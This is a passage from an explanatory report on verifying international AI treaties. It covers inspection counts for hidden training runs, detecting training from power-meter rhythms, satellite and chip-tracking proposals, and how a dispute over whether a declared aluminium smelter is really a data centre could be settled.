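| 10<sup>26</sup> | 2,649 (131 sites) | 1,627 (18 sites) | 329 (1 site) | 6,748 |
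| 10<sup>27</sup> | 267 (1,313 sites) | 181 (174 sites) | 77 (12 sites) | 804 |

The largest runs are the easiest to detect, because inspectors need to find only one island and a large run has many. When S is large, the formula for a 95% target simplifies to about 3N/S visits, so a run with ten times as many islands takes a tenth as many inspections to detect. Splitting a run into smaller islands increases both the number of sites that could host one and the number of islands inspectors could find. When island size falls from 128 chips to 16, the number of possible hosts grows about elevenfold and the number of islands about sevenfold, so the two effects largely cancel.

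Parshall chose the two-year period because, under a treaty that slowed AI progress, a longer run would fall behind one started later with better methods. At today's pace, the limit would be about four and a half months. A run that has to finish in a fifth of the time needs about five times as many chips, and therefore about five times as many islands, so the shorter limit would leave the number of inspections per year about the same for a run spread over many sites.

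Parshall compares his totals with the roughly 30,000 inspections a year carried out by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator. Every figure in the table is lower, except for a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations with islands of unknown size. If only half the visits succeed and the utility uses the crude 20% test, a run spread over many sites takes about four times as many inspections. That is about 10,600 a year for the 16-chip islands at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, well below the regulator's total, but about 96,000 at 10<sup>25</sup>.

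The comparison counts visits but mostly leaves out how difficult they are. A safety inspector looks for hazards in plain view at a workplace whose owner expects inspections, whereas someone searching for AI chips needs access to every room and has to recognise an undeclared cluster among ordinary servers. Parshall reports that 116,000 US commercial buildings contain a data centre room, so inspectors would keep finding computers that have nothing to do with AI training. Nobody has measured d. The number of possible hosts is also partly a guess, because above 13 MW it comes from a model based on each industry's employment and electricity use.

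Whether 95% is the right target depends on what the other side stands to gain. In Parshall's model, someone breaks the rules only if the probability of being caught, P, satisfies:

P < gain / (gain + penalty)

A 95% chance of discovery deters anyone whose gain is less than 19 times the penalty. That may be enough to deter a company facing closure and prosecution, but it may not deter a government that expects a decisive advantage from a powerful AI model.

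### Stolen electricity in British Columbia

Utilities have found thousands of hidden loads about the size of Parshall's smallest island. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year from the province's power company, BC Hydro. That is an average of 97 MW, or 1.6% of the company's sales. Parshall estimates from police seizure records that each site had 20–32 kW of lighting, which implies 3,000–4,800 sites. Including fans and cooling would raise the power per site and could lower the estimate to 1,200–1,700 sites.

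BC Hydro responded with smart meters and a system that compared the electricity entering each part of the network with the total on the customers' meters. A gap larger than the expected losses meant that someone was stealing power. CIA economists had attempted the same subtraction for the Urals, but BC Hydro had meters at both ends. By December 2015 the system had 9,116 measuring points, mostly devices already on the grid. They covered 1,482 feeders, the lines that carry power from a substation to a neighbourhood. Investigators then searched each suspicious section on foot. BC Hydro reported that theft fell by more than 80%, though an opposition politician disputed its figures.

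The feeder comparisons explain only a small part of the fall in theft. Theft had been falling since 2012, and BC Hydro didn't begin connecting the grid devices to its theft detection system until October 2014. Smart meters and analysis of individual transformers came first. More importantly, this kind of comparison reveals only electricity that nobody pays for. An island that pays its bill adds the same amount to both figures being compared, so the difference between them doesn't change.

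A smaller case in Chelan County, Washington, is a closer precedent because most of the people involved were paying customers. The county's utility looked for cryptocurrency miners who had installed large loads without approval, partly by watching for sustained jumps in consumption. By March 2018 it had found 28 operations and shut down 19. In Sacramento, the municipal utility gave police lists of customers who used unusually large amounts of power. The threshold was 2,800 kilowatt-hours a month by 2023, according to filings in a lawsuit against the utility. That is an average of 3.8 kW, or about a seventh of what a 16-chip island uses. The lawsuit shows that searching customers' meter data can be legally contentious even when it works.

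These utilities were all looking for stolen power or for loads on small customers' premises. None of the cases involved a willing host hundreds of times larger than the load it was masking. The only evidence about that situation is Parshall's inspection calculations.

### The rhythm of a training run

A faster meter could show the rhythm of a site's power use as well as the amount. In each step of AI training, the chips calculate together at high power, then draw less while they exchange results. They all start the next step at the same moment, so the site's total power rises and falls regularly.

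Kimpson and colleagues wanted to detect this rhythm at the point where electricity enters a data centre. In their scenario, the operator has declared that the site only runs inference, and an inspector uses a tamper-evident meter to check whether it is training a model. They had no recordings from a large facility, so they generated artificial ones with a power model from Ko and Zhu (2025), *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*. Ko and Zhu built it to study a danger to the grid. In their simulations, data centres whose power draw pulsed about once a second made the frequency of the whole network oscillate. In the power model, a training run completes 0.5 to 1.5 steps a second, and its power drops by about 30% while the chips communicate.

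The rhythm wanders as chips slow down or overheat, so a test for one fixed frequency soon loses it. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a drifting tone. It divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and calculates how strong each frequency is in each frame. It then looks for the path through the frames with the highest score:

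V = (1/n) × [Σ L(f<sub>j</sub>, j) − λ × Σ |f<sub>j</sub> − f<sub>j−1</sub>|]

n is the number of frames, and f<sub>j</sub> is the frequency band that the path occupies in frame j. L measures how far that band stands out from the others in the same frame. The second sum counts how many bands the path jumps between one frame and the next, and λ sets the penalty for each jump. A real training rhythm moves slowly and scores well. Random noise may be strong at one frequency in one frame and at a distant one in the next, so any path that follows it pays a heavy penalty.

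When the operator did not try to disguise the training, the method detected at least 96% of runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm rate of 1%. When the rhythm drifted by up to 0.4 cycles a second, it detected every run, while the better of two fixed-frequency tests detected 23%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

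With a 1% false alarm rate, a data centre with no large training run would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 five-minute periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from successive periods into a single result. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, this raised three false alarms. They also simulated eight ways of disguising the rhythm. Only one kind seriously weakened the method, and its strongest form hid training in 73% of five-minute periods. With a full day of data, the method still detected 87% of the runs. In experiments with a very small language model, disguising training in this way required 93–267% more computing to reach the same result. It is unknown whether the increase would be as large for a leading model.

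### Simulated rhythms and recorded ones

All these detection rates come from a simulation that doesn't match the existing recordings very well. The training jobs that Parshall examined had a step every 10–16 seconds, and Xie and colleagues found 10–13 seconds. Kimpson and colleagues searched for rhythms that repeat every 0.6–3.3 seconds (0.3–1.7 cycles a second), so the basic rhythm of the recorded jobs is much too slow for their search. A pulse with sharp edges also contains faster frequencies, some within that range, but nobody has tested whether the method could follow them.

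The slow recordings may be unrepresentative because they come from jobs on 16 chips or fewer. Much of Xie and colleagues' evidence also comes from the same public dataset that Parshall used. Parshall also cites measurements of a larger job whose strongest fluctuations were between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second. Inspectors could widen the search to include slower fluctuations, but this would require longer frames. They would first need recordings from large training runs to know which frequencies to search.

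Inference could also trigger a false detection of training. Kimpson and colleagues assumed that inference has no regular rhythm, but Xie and colleagues found one in their recordings. It repeats about 1.3 times a second (once every 0.75 seconds), which is inside the range where the method searches for training. The rhythm is weak, since all fluctuations faster than one second made up less than 1% of the variation in the chips' power. But the method measures how much a rhythm stands out from nearby frequencies, so a weak one could still trigger it. Across many servers running independently, the fluctuations would partly cancel out. Finding out whether enough would remain to cause false alarms would require a recording from a real inference site.

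A threshold that looks safe in theory can also fail on real electrical noise. Parshall added recorded training jobs to real readings from two campuses in California and tried to detect them. At one campus, a standard test that should have given a false alarm in about 0.1 of 120 hours gave one in 37–110 of them, because the background changed from hour to hour. He had to set thresholds from each meter's own history. With those thresholds, he could detect the pulse of a 16-chip island in every hour under favourable conditions, but in less favourable ones, ordinary loads masked it even in the building's own meter readings. Parshall says AI wrote the appendices that describe these tests, so they need an independent check more than most.

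### Which other loads pulse once a second?

Kimpson and colleagues tested a set of classifiers that combined the tracking score with other measurements. They ran them on several simulated loads that only resemble training, including a repetitive scientific calculation, inference requests arriving in regular bursts, and a power controller switching back and forth. The classifiers labelled each of these loads as training at least 97% of the time. A regular rhythm therefore shows that something at the site is drawing power in pulses, but inspectors would still have to find out what it is.

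None of the loads was a factory, so physics is the main guide to which industries could be mistaken for AI training. The best candidates are machines with a regular stroke. Stamping presses often work at 20–60 strokes a minute, within the range that Kimpson and colleagues searched. Oil-well pumps make several strokes a minute, much like the slower recorded jobs. One of Parshall's campuses had equipment that pulsed at exactly one cycle a second and at about 1.17. Such machines could confuse a search for small islands, but a press rarely draws more than a few megawatts, so it could hardly be mistaken for a large AI site. An arc furnace is big enough, but its fluctuations are irregular, so it would be more likely to mask a nearby data centre's rhythm than to resemble it.

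A fast meter on the supply line should be able to distinguish a working potline from a large training run within minutes, which no satellite instrument can do, although nobody has published such a comparison. A potline's load varies slightly because gas bubbles escaping from under the anodes make each pot's voltage fluctuate roughly once a second. The pots fluctuate independently, so most of the effect cancels out. If each pot's voltage varied by 1%, the total for 450 pots would vary by 1% divided by the square root of 450, or about 0.05%, which is less than 0.4 MW for the example smelter. In a data centre with the same total load of 760 MW, the computers would use about 630 MW. If one training run occupied all of them and their power dropped by 30% at every step, the load would swing by about 190 MW before any smoothing.

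Some data centres may show no rhythm either. Grid operators dislike large swings in demand, and companies are installing batteries and other equipment to smooth them. If a site smoothed its load completely, inspectors could not tell it from a potline with even the fastest meter outside the fence. They would need a meter between the smoothing equipment and the chips. Faster fluctuations might remain. *Grid-Aware Assessment of Forced Oscillations from Spatially Distributed Large Loads* (2026) cites a study of a 14.7-cycle-a-second oscillation from a data centre. Pulses that fast are unlikely to be training steps and more probably come from power supplies.

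### Who owns the meters?

Parshall's main test needs only 15-minute or hourly readings, which about 85% of US commercial meters can collect. Detecting a training rhythm requires much more frequent readings. Most installed meters sample the current thousands of times a second but store only the totals. By one industry estimate, newer models that can analyse faster readings made up about 4% of US smart meters in 2021. Parshall found no US utility that streams readings from commercial meters more than once a second, except in pilot projects.

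Fast meters on every line would also produce far too many false alarms. Parshall tuned his detector to give about one a day per line, which would add up to about six million a month across the roughly 200,000 feeder lines in the United States. Inspectors would apply Kimpson and colleagues' method only to data centres they already knew about, which avoids this problem but means the method can't find an undeclared one.

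Both studies also assume that the meter readings haven't been falsified. Parshall limits his conclusions to a country searching its own grid with meters it trusts, and he leaves out power generated off the grid, such as power from the turbines at Colossus. If one government wanted to check another, the suspected country would have to hand over its utilities' records, give foreign inspectors access to its substations, and let them install or test the meters.

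Satellites can't fill this gap, because even twenty thermal images a day would be too few to calculate a load factor, let alone detect a cycle that repeats every second. They can, however, locate the large industrial sites where a meter would be most useful. The fifty or so US sites that average 150 MW or more make a manageable list, but 235,000 sites could mask a 16-chip island, and images of the outside would give inspectors almost no basis for choosing among them.

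## What proposed AI treaties ask of satellites and power data

Parshall's inspectors could read their own country's meters, but a government that suspects another country of running an undeclared data centre has no such access unless an agreement grants it. Several proposals for AI treaties address how much a state can learn from outside and what access the other country should have to give. They differ most on the role of satellites, which could be used to find undeclared sites, to choose which sites to visit, or to back up records of who owns AI chips.

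### Finding sites without permission

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives satellites the most prominent role. It lists ten ways to detect banned training runs or data centres. A state can use five of them, including remote sensing and energy monitoring, without the suspect's consent. Arms control specialists call such methods national technical means. Their great advantage is that a suspect state can't refuse to be photographed from orbit, and the other side doesn't have to trust its declarations.

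Wasil and colleagues expect sharp optical images to show specialised cooling units and deliveries of computing equipment. They think infrared is especially promising because the heat from chips is hard to hide. They also propose using grid data or measuring devices to estimate the energy reaching a site, then converting that estimate into computing capacity. They cite as a precedent economists who checked China's reported growth against its energy consumption.

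The conversion works only if the site is already known to be a data centre. Heat alone wouldn't confirm that, because a smelter also gives off hundreds of megawatts. Wasil and colleagues warn of a version of this problem, in which a state could disguise a data centre as another high-energy facility, such as a power plant. They therefore recommend combining several imperfect methods.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more doubtful. They write in their notes that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others and may struggle to distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings. They still rate the feasibility of both optical and infrared satellites as "high", with less than a year needed to put them to use. The rating means that they know of no major technical hurdle, assuming political will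 like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and doesn't measure how often satellites would be right.

They suggest cooling equipment as the most likely difference, which fits Epoch AI's experience. They also suggest looking for sites that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because the chips run constantly, but an aluminium smelter's potline would meet that criterion too.

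### How nuclear inspectors use satellite images

Satellites have verified a treaty on their own before. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the first US–Soviet limits on nuclear missiles relied entirely on national technical means, because the Soviet Union rejected inspections as an opening for spies. Later treaties made satellite verification easier. The two sides agreed not to jam satellites or hide mobile missiles under nets, and START I required different types of missile to look different, but no such rule requires data centres to look different from factories.

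The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries without nuclear weapons aren't making them, uses satellite images in a more modest way. States have to give the agency design information about their nuclear facilities, such as floor plans. Inspectors check this information by visiting the facilities, measuring rooms and looking at satellite images, which they also use to plan inspections. Inspectors of declared data centres could likewise compare the cooling equipment and substations in an image with the owner's description before they arrive.

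Baker divides the separate task of finding undeclared facilities into two steps. First, cheap methods that raise many false alarms pick out suspect places. Then slower, more reliable methods establish what is there. He compares this to testing pooled samples for a disease and then retesting individuals. Under this plan, a satellite search that flags a thousand ordinary buildings along with ten data centres could be a reasonable first step, as long as somebody has the right to carry out the second.

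The IAEA has a poor record on the first step, finding suspect sites. Baker concludes that the agency learns of them mainly through voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies and has no comprehensive process for finding them itself. In the early 1990s, Iraq came close to making nuclear weapons in secret facilities, when the agency's agreements dealt only with known facilities.

Governments responded by negotiating the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement. More than half of the countries concerned have since adopted it. It allows inspectors to visit a wide range of nuclear-related sites at 24 hours' notice. With some exceptions, they can also go anywhere else in the country, but there they must first take environmental samples, such as dust wiped from a surface. They can look around and take other measurements only if the samples don't resolve the question. A state that can't provide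 access must try to satisfy the agency at adjacent locations or by other means.

Rights like these take a long time to negotiate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the IAEA's model inspection agreement came thirteen years after the agency's founding. To protect trade secrets, the paper proposes limiting AI inspections to the largest clusters and perhaps to randomly chosen chips or racks. That might work well at a declared data centre, but a supposed smelter has no declared racks to choose from, so inspectors would need the right to walk through the buildings.

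### Images as a reason to visit

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the research institute RAND, applies this division of labour to AI. It sets out six layers of verification, each intended to be enough on its own if fully developed. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work.

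Baker and colleagues include satellite images among 15 supplementary mechanisms rather than the six. These mechanisms are too limited or too easy to evade to complete any part of the task. Images and public information would be used to identify suspect sites, which inspectors would then visit. Baker and colleagues expect this to work badly against well-hidden sites and against training spread over many small clusters.

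Their best argument for keeping satellites is that hiding a data centre from them usually costs more and involves more people than building one in the open, and any of those people could talk. Satellites might therefore lead to a site's exposure without photographing anything suspicious. The effect is probably weaker at an existing industrial site, where contractors and heavy deliveries are normal.

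Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also give satellites a supporting role, but for a different reason. They want to verify what the computers are doing, and an image of a data centre shows only its rough scale, not whether its chips are running a permitted job or a banned one.

In one version of the scheme, monitoring hardware inside each declared data centre produces cryptographic commitments, short codes that can later prove which data passed through without revealing the data in the meantime. The states then run their checks in a neutral data centre they have built and secured together.

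That scheme covers only the sites a state has declared. Satellites, intelligence and grid data would help to show whether the list is complete. Harack and colleagues explain that this is the harder part because a state can easily show that a facility exists, but proving that there are no others means ruling out every place one might be.

Harack and colleagues think grid data could help to find undisclosed data centres, although it reveals very little about what the computers are calculating. But a detailed map of a country's power network would also be useful to anyone planning to attack it. As a possible solution, the state suspected of hiding data centres could submit its grid data to a neutral data centre, the accusing state could submit its own estimates, and both would receive only the answers to agreed questions. Harack and colleagues warn that well-chosen questions could still reveal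 more about the grid than intended, and that the accuser's estimates could reveal how much its intelligence agencies know.

### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart would put most of the effort into tracking chips, mainly because a state could split a large training run across many small sites. A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. That is less than any site Clymer's classifier is known to find reliably. Twenty such clusters would hold 100,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart argue that even if splitting the run made it 30% more expensive, a government determined to break an agreement could afford it.

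They add that most data centres have nothing to do with AI. They cite a 2024 estimate that work other than AI used more than 80% of data centres' electricity, a share that has probably fallen since. A search for buildings would therefore lead inspectors to many irrelevant sites, including some that run secret government networks. Chips come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants, so monitors could count them there.

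Tracking would begin with a count of existing chips, based on declarations and visits. Cameras and seals could then show whether anyone had moved them. Newer chips might also report their own location. A trusted server would send a chip a coded challenge that only that chip could answer, and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the reply sets a limit on the distance:

d ≤ c × t / 2

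Here d is the distance from the server, c is the speed of light and t is the time between challenge and reply. A reply after two milliseconds puts the chip within 300 km of the server. That shows the chip is still in roughly the right region, but not which building it is in. The method also works only if nobody can copy the secret key stored in the chip.

If a chip stops responding, its owner must explain why, but the monitors still don't know where it is and would have to go back to looking for buildings. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge this and recommend monitoring both chips and data centre construction. They also propose a register of data centres that use more than 1 MW, which satellite analysts could check images against.

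The proposals are therefore closer than their emphasis suggests, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about two facts, how large a site must be to matter and how complete the chip records are. Satellites can find most candidates if only sites as large as a smelter matter, and the problem is then telling them apart, but a satellite search would miss too many if clusters of 5,000 chips matter, as Scher and Thiergart assume, and as Harack and colleagues do too. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, more than a fifth of leading AI chips have no known owner, so for now the chip records also have large gaps.

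### Underground and underwater sites

Overhead detection works less well when a site is underground or underwater. Scher and Thiergart note that intelligence agencies already have geophysical methods for detecting underground construction, but these may not distinguish a data centre from other underground structures.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines a hypothetical underwater site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, drawing 150–200 MW. By its rough calculations, satellites would be unlikely to detect the site's heat unless the water was shallow or calm. Cameras and radar couldn't see the site directly either. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of its transformers, but ships and wind farms make a similar sound.

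Construction would be much easier to detect. The site would need dozens of pressure-resistant hulls, and Teague and colleagues assume that only 20–30 shipyards worldwide could make them. It would also need a heavy power cable, which perhaps 20–30 ships can lay. Satellites can monitor both the yards and the ships. This wouldn't help if the cable was laid before monitoring began, or if the work looked like an ordinary commercial project.

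Repairs might also reveal an underwater site. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Many common faults in such clusters require someone to unplug or clean a part by hand, so an underwater site would need frequent visits or a lot of spare equipment. No existing underwater site comes close to this scale, and a partly submerged data centre near Shanghai was running at only 2.3 MW in May 2026.

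Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would be more likely to put a data centre underground or in an ordinary-looking industrial building than on the seabed, and that the industrial building would be the easiest of the three to set up. If they are right, disputes over whether a building is really a factory are a more pressing problem for a treaty than seabed data centres.

### Settling a dispute over a smelter

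Suppose one state has declared a 760 MW site to be an aluminium smelter, and another suspects it is a data centre. How they could settle the matter depends on the role their agreement gives to satellites.

If satellite data were the only evidence, the accused state would not have to reveal anything. The accuser could publish commercial images, whereas states often withhold what their spies have learned to protect their sources. Rows of new cooling units beside the halls would be persuasive evidence of a data centre. But at a site with old potline halls and no obvious cooling, the images could leave the question open for years, and an honest smelter owner would have no agreed way to end the suspicion.

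Treating the images as grounds for an inspection would work much better. The Additional Protocol's approach of taking samples first and seeking access later suits a smelter well. Inspectors could first collect air outside the fence. Extra CF4 in several downwind samples would show that pots were running, while disclosing almost nothing else about the plant. If the samples contained no extra CF4, the inspectors would have good reason to go in.

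Wasil and colleagues suggest short-notice "challenge" inspections like those under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Twenty-four hours' notice would be short enough to expose a data centre disguised as a smelter, because restarting an idle potline takes far longer than a day, and 760 MW of AI computers would fill around 6,000 racks, too many to remove overnight. Inspectors inside the halls could see within minutes whether the pots were making metal.

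A working smelter that shares its site with a smaller data centre is a harder case. Scher and Thiergart propose "power accounting" for declared data centres, in which inspectors compare the electricity that the listed chips should use with the amount the site actually draws. At a smelter, inspectors could apply the same idea to the pots:

unexplained power = total supply − (I × V) − other metered uses and losses

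The potline's power is I × V, where I is its current and V is the voltage across the whole line. Here it is about 760 MW. If the measurements of total supply and potline power are each accurate to 1%, the error in the difference is about 11 MW. The 32 MW of hidden computing in Parshall's example would be detectable, but a 6 MW cluster would be smaller than the error, so inspectors would have to search the buildings for it or use better meters.

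Trade records could support either side. The example smelter needs about 2,600 tonnes of alumina a day, and the sellers, shipping companies and ports keep their own records of it. In a case from Baker's nuclear study, Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral, to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. Syria also stopped the deliveries after the destruction of a building that the agency later concluded was very likely a nuclear reactor. To invent a smelter's deliveries, a state would have to forge papers for every shipment and make them match the records of companies it might not control.

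A chip register would instead show whether the accused state has enough unaccounted-for chips to fill the site. Fairwater Atlanta, a data centre with about the same electrical load as the disputed site, holds roughly 310,000 Nvidia B200 chips. The register could clear the smelter only if the country had far fewer chips than that unaccounted for. A complete register would clear every other suspicious building of that size at the same time, which inspecting a single site cannot do.

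The table compares what the accused state would have to give up. The times are rough estimates.

| Evidence | Time needed | What it would settle | What the accused state reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air samples outside the fence | Days | Whether a conventional smelter is running | Almost nothing |
| Visit to the potline halls | A day or two | Whether the pots are making metal | Layout and equipment |
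| Meters on the supply and potline | Days | Whether tens of megawatts go elsewhere | Current, voltage and efficiency |
| Alumina and metal records | Weeks | Whether output matches the declared smelter | Suppliers, customers and perhaps prices |
| National chip register | Quick if a complete one exists | Whether enough chips are missing to fill the site | Who holds AI chips across the country, and where |

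Most of the information a smelter would reveal is commercial, and producers such as Qatalum already publish some of it. A chip register is far more sensitive. Harack and colleagues expect armed forces to resist disclosing where their chips are, since an enemy could use the list to choose targets. A state might therefore refuse to open its register for reasons unrelated to the smelter.

The accused state would have much less excuse for refusing air samples. The IAEA can report a state to the UN Security Council when it cannot verify compliance, even without proof of a violation, though Baker finds that in practice it does so only when the evidence is fairly clear. An AI agreement with the same rule could require the accused state to allow the least intrusive test first, and treat a refusal as grounds for demanding a full inspection.
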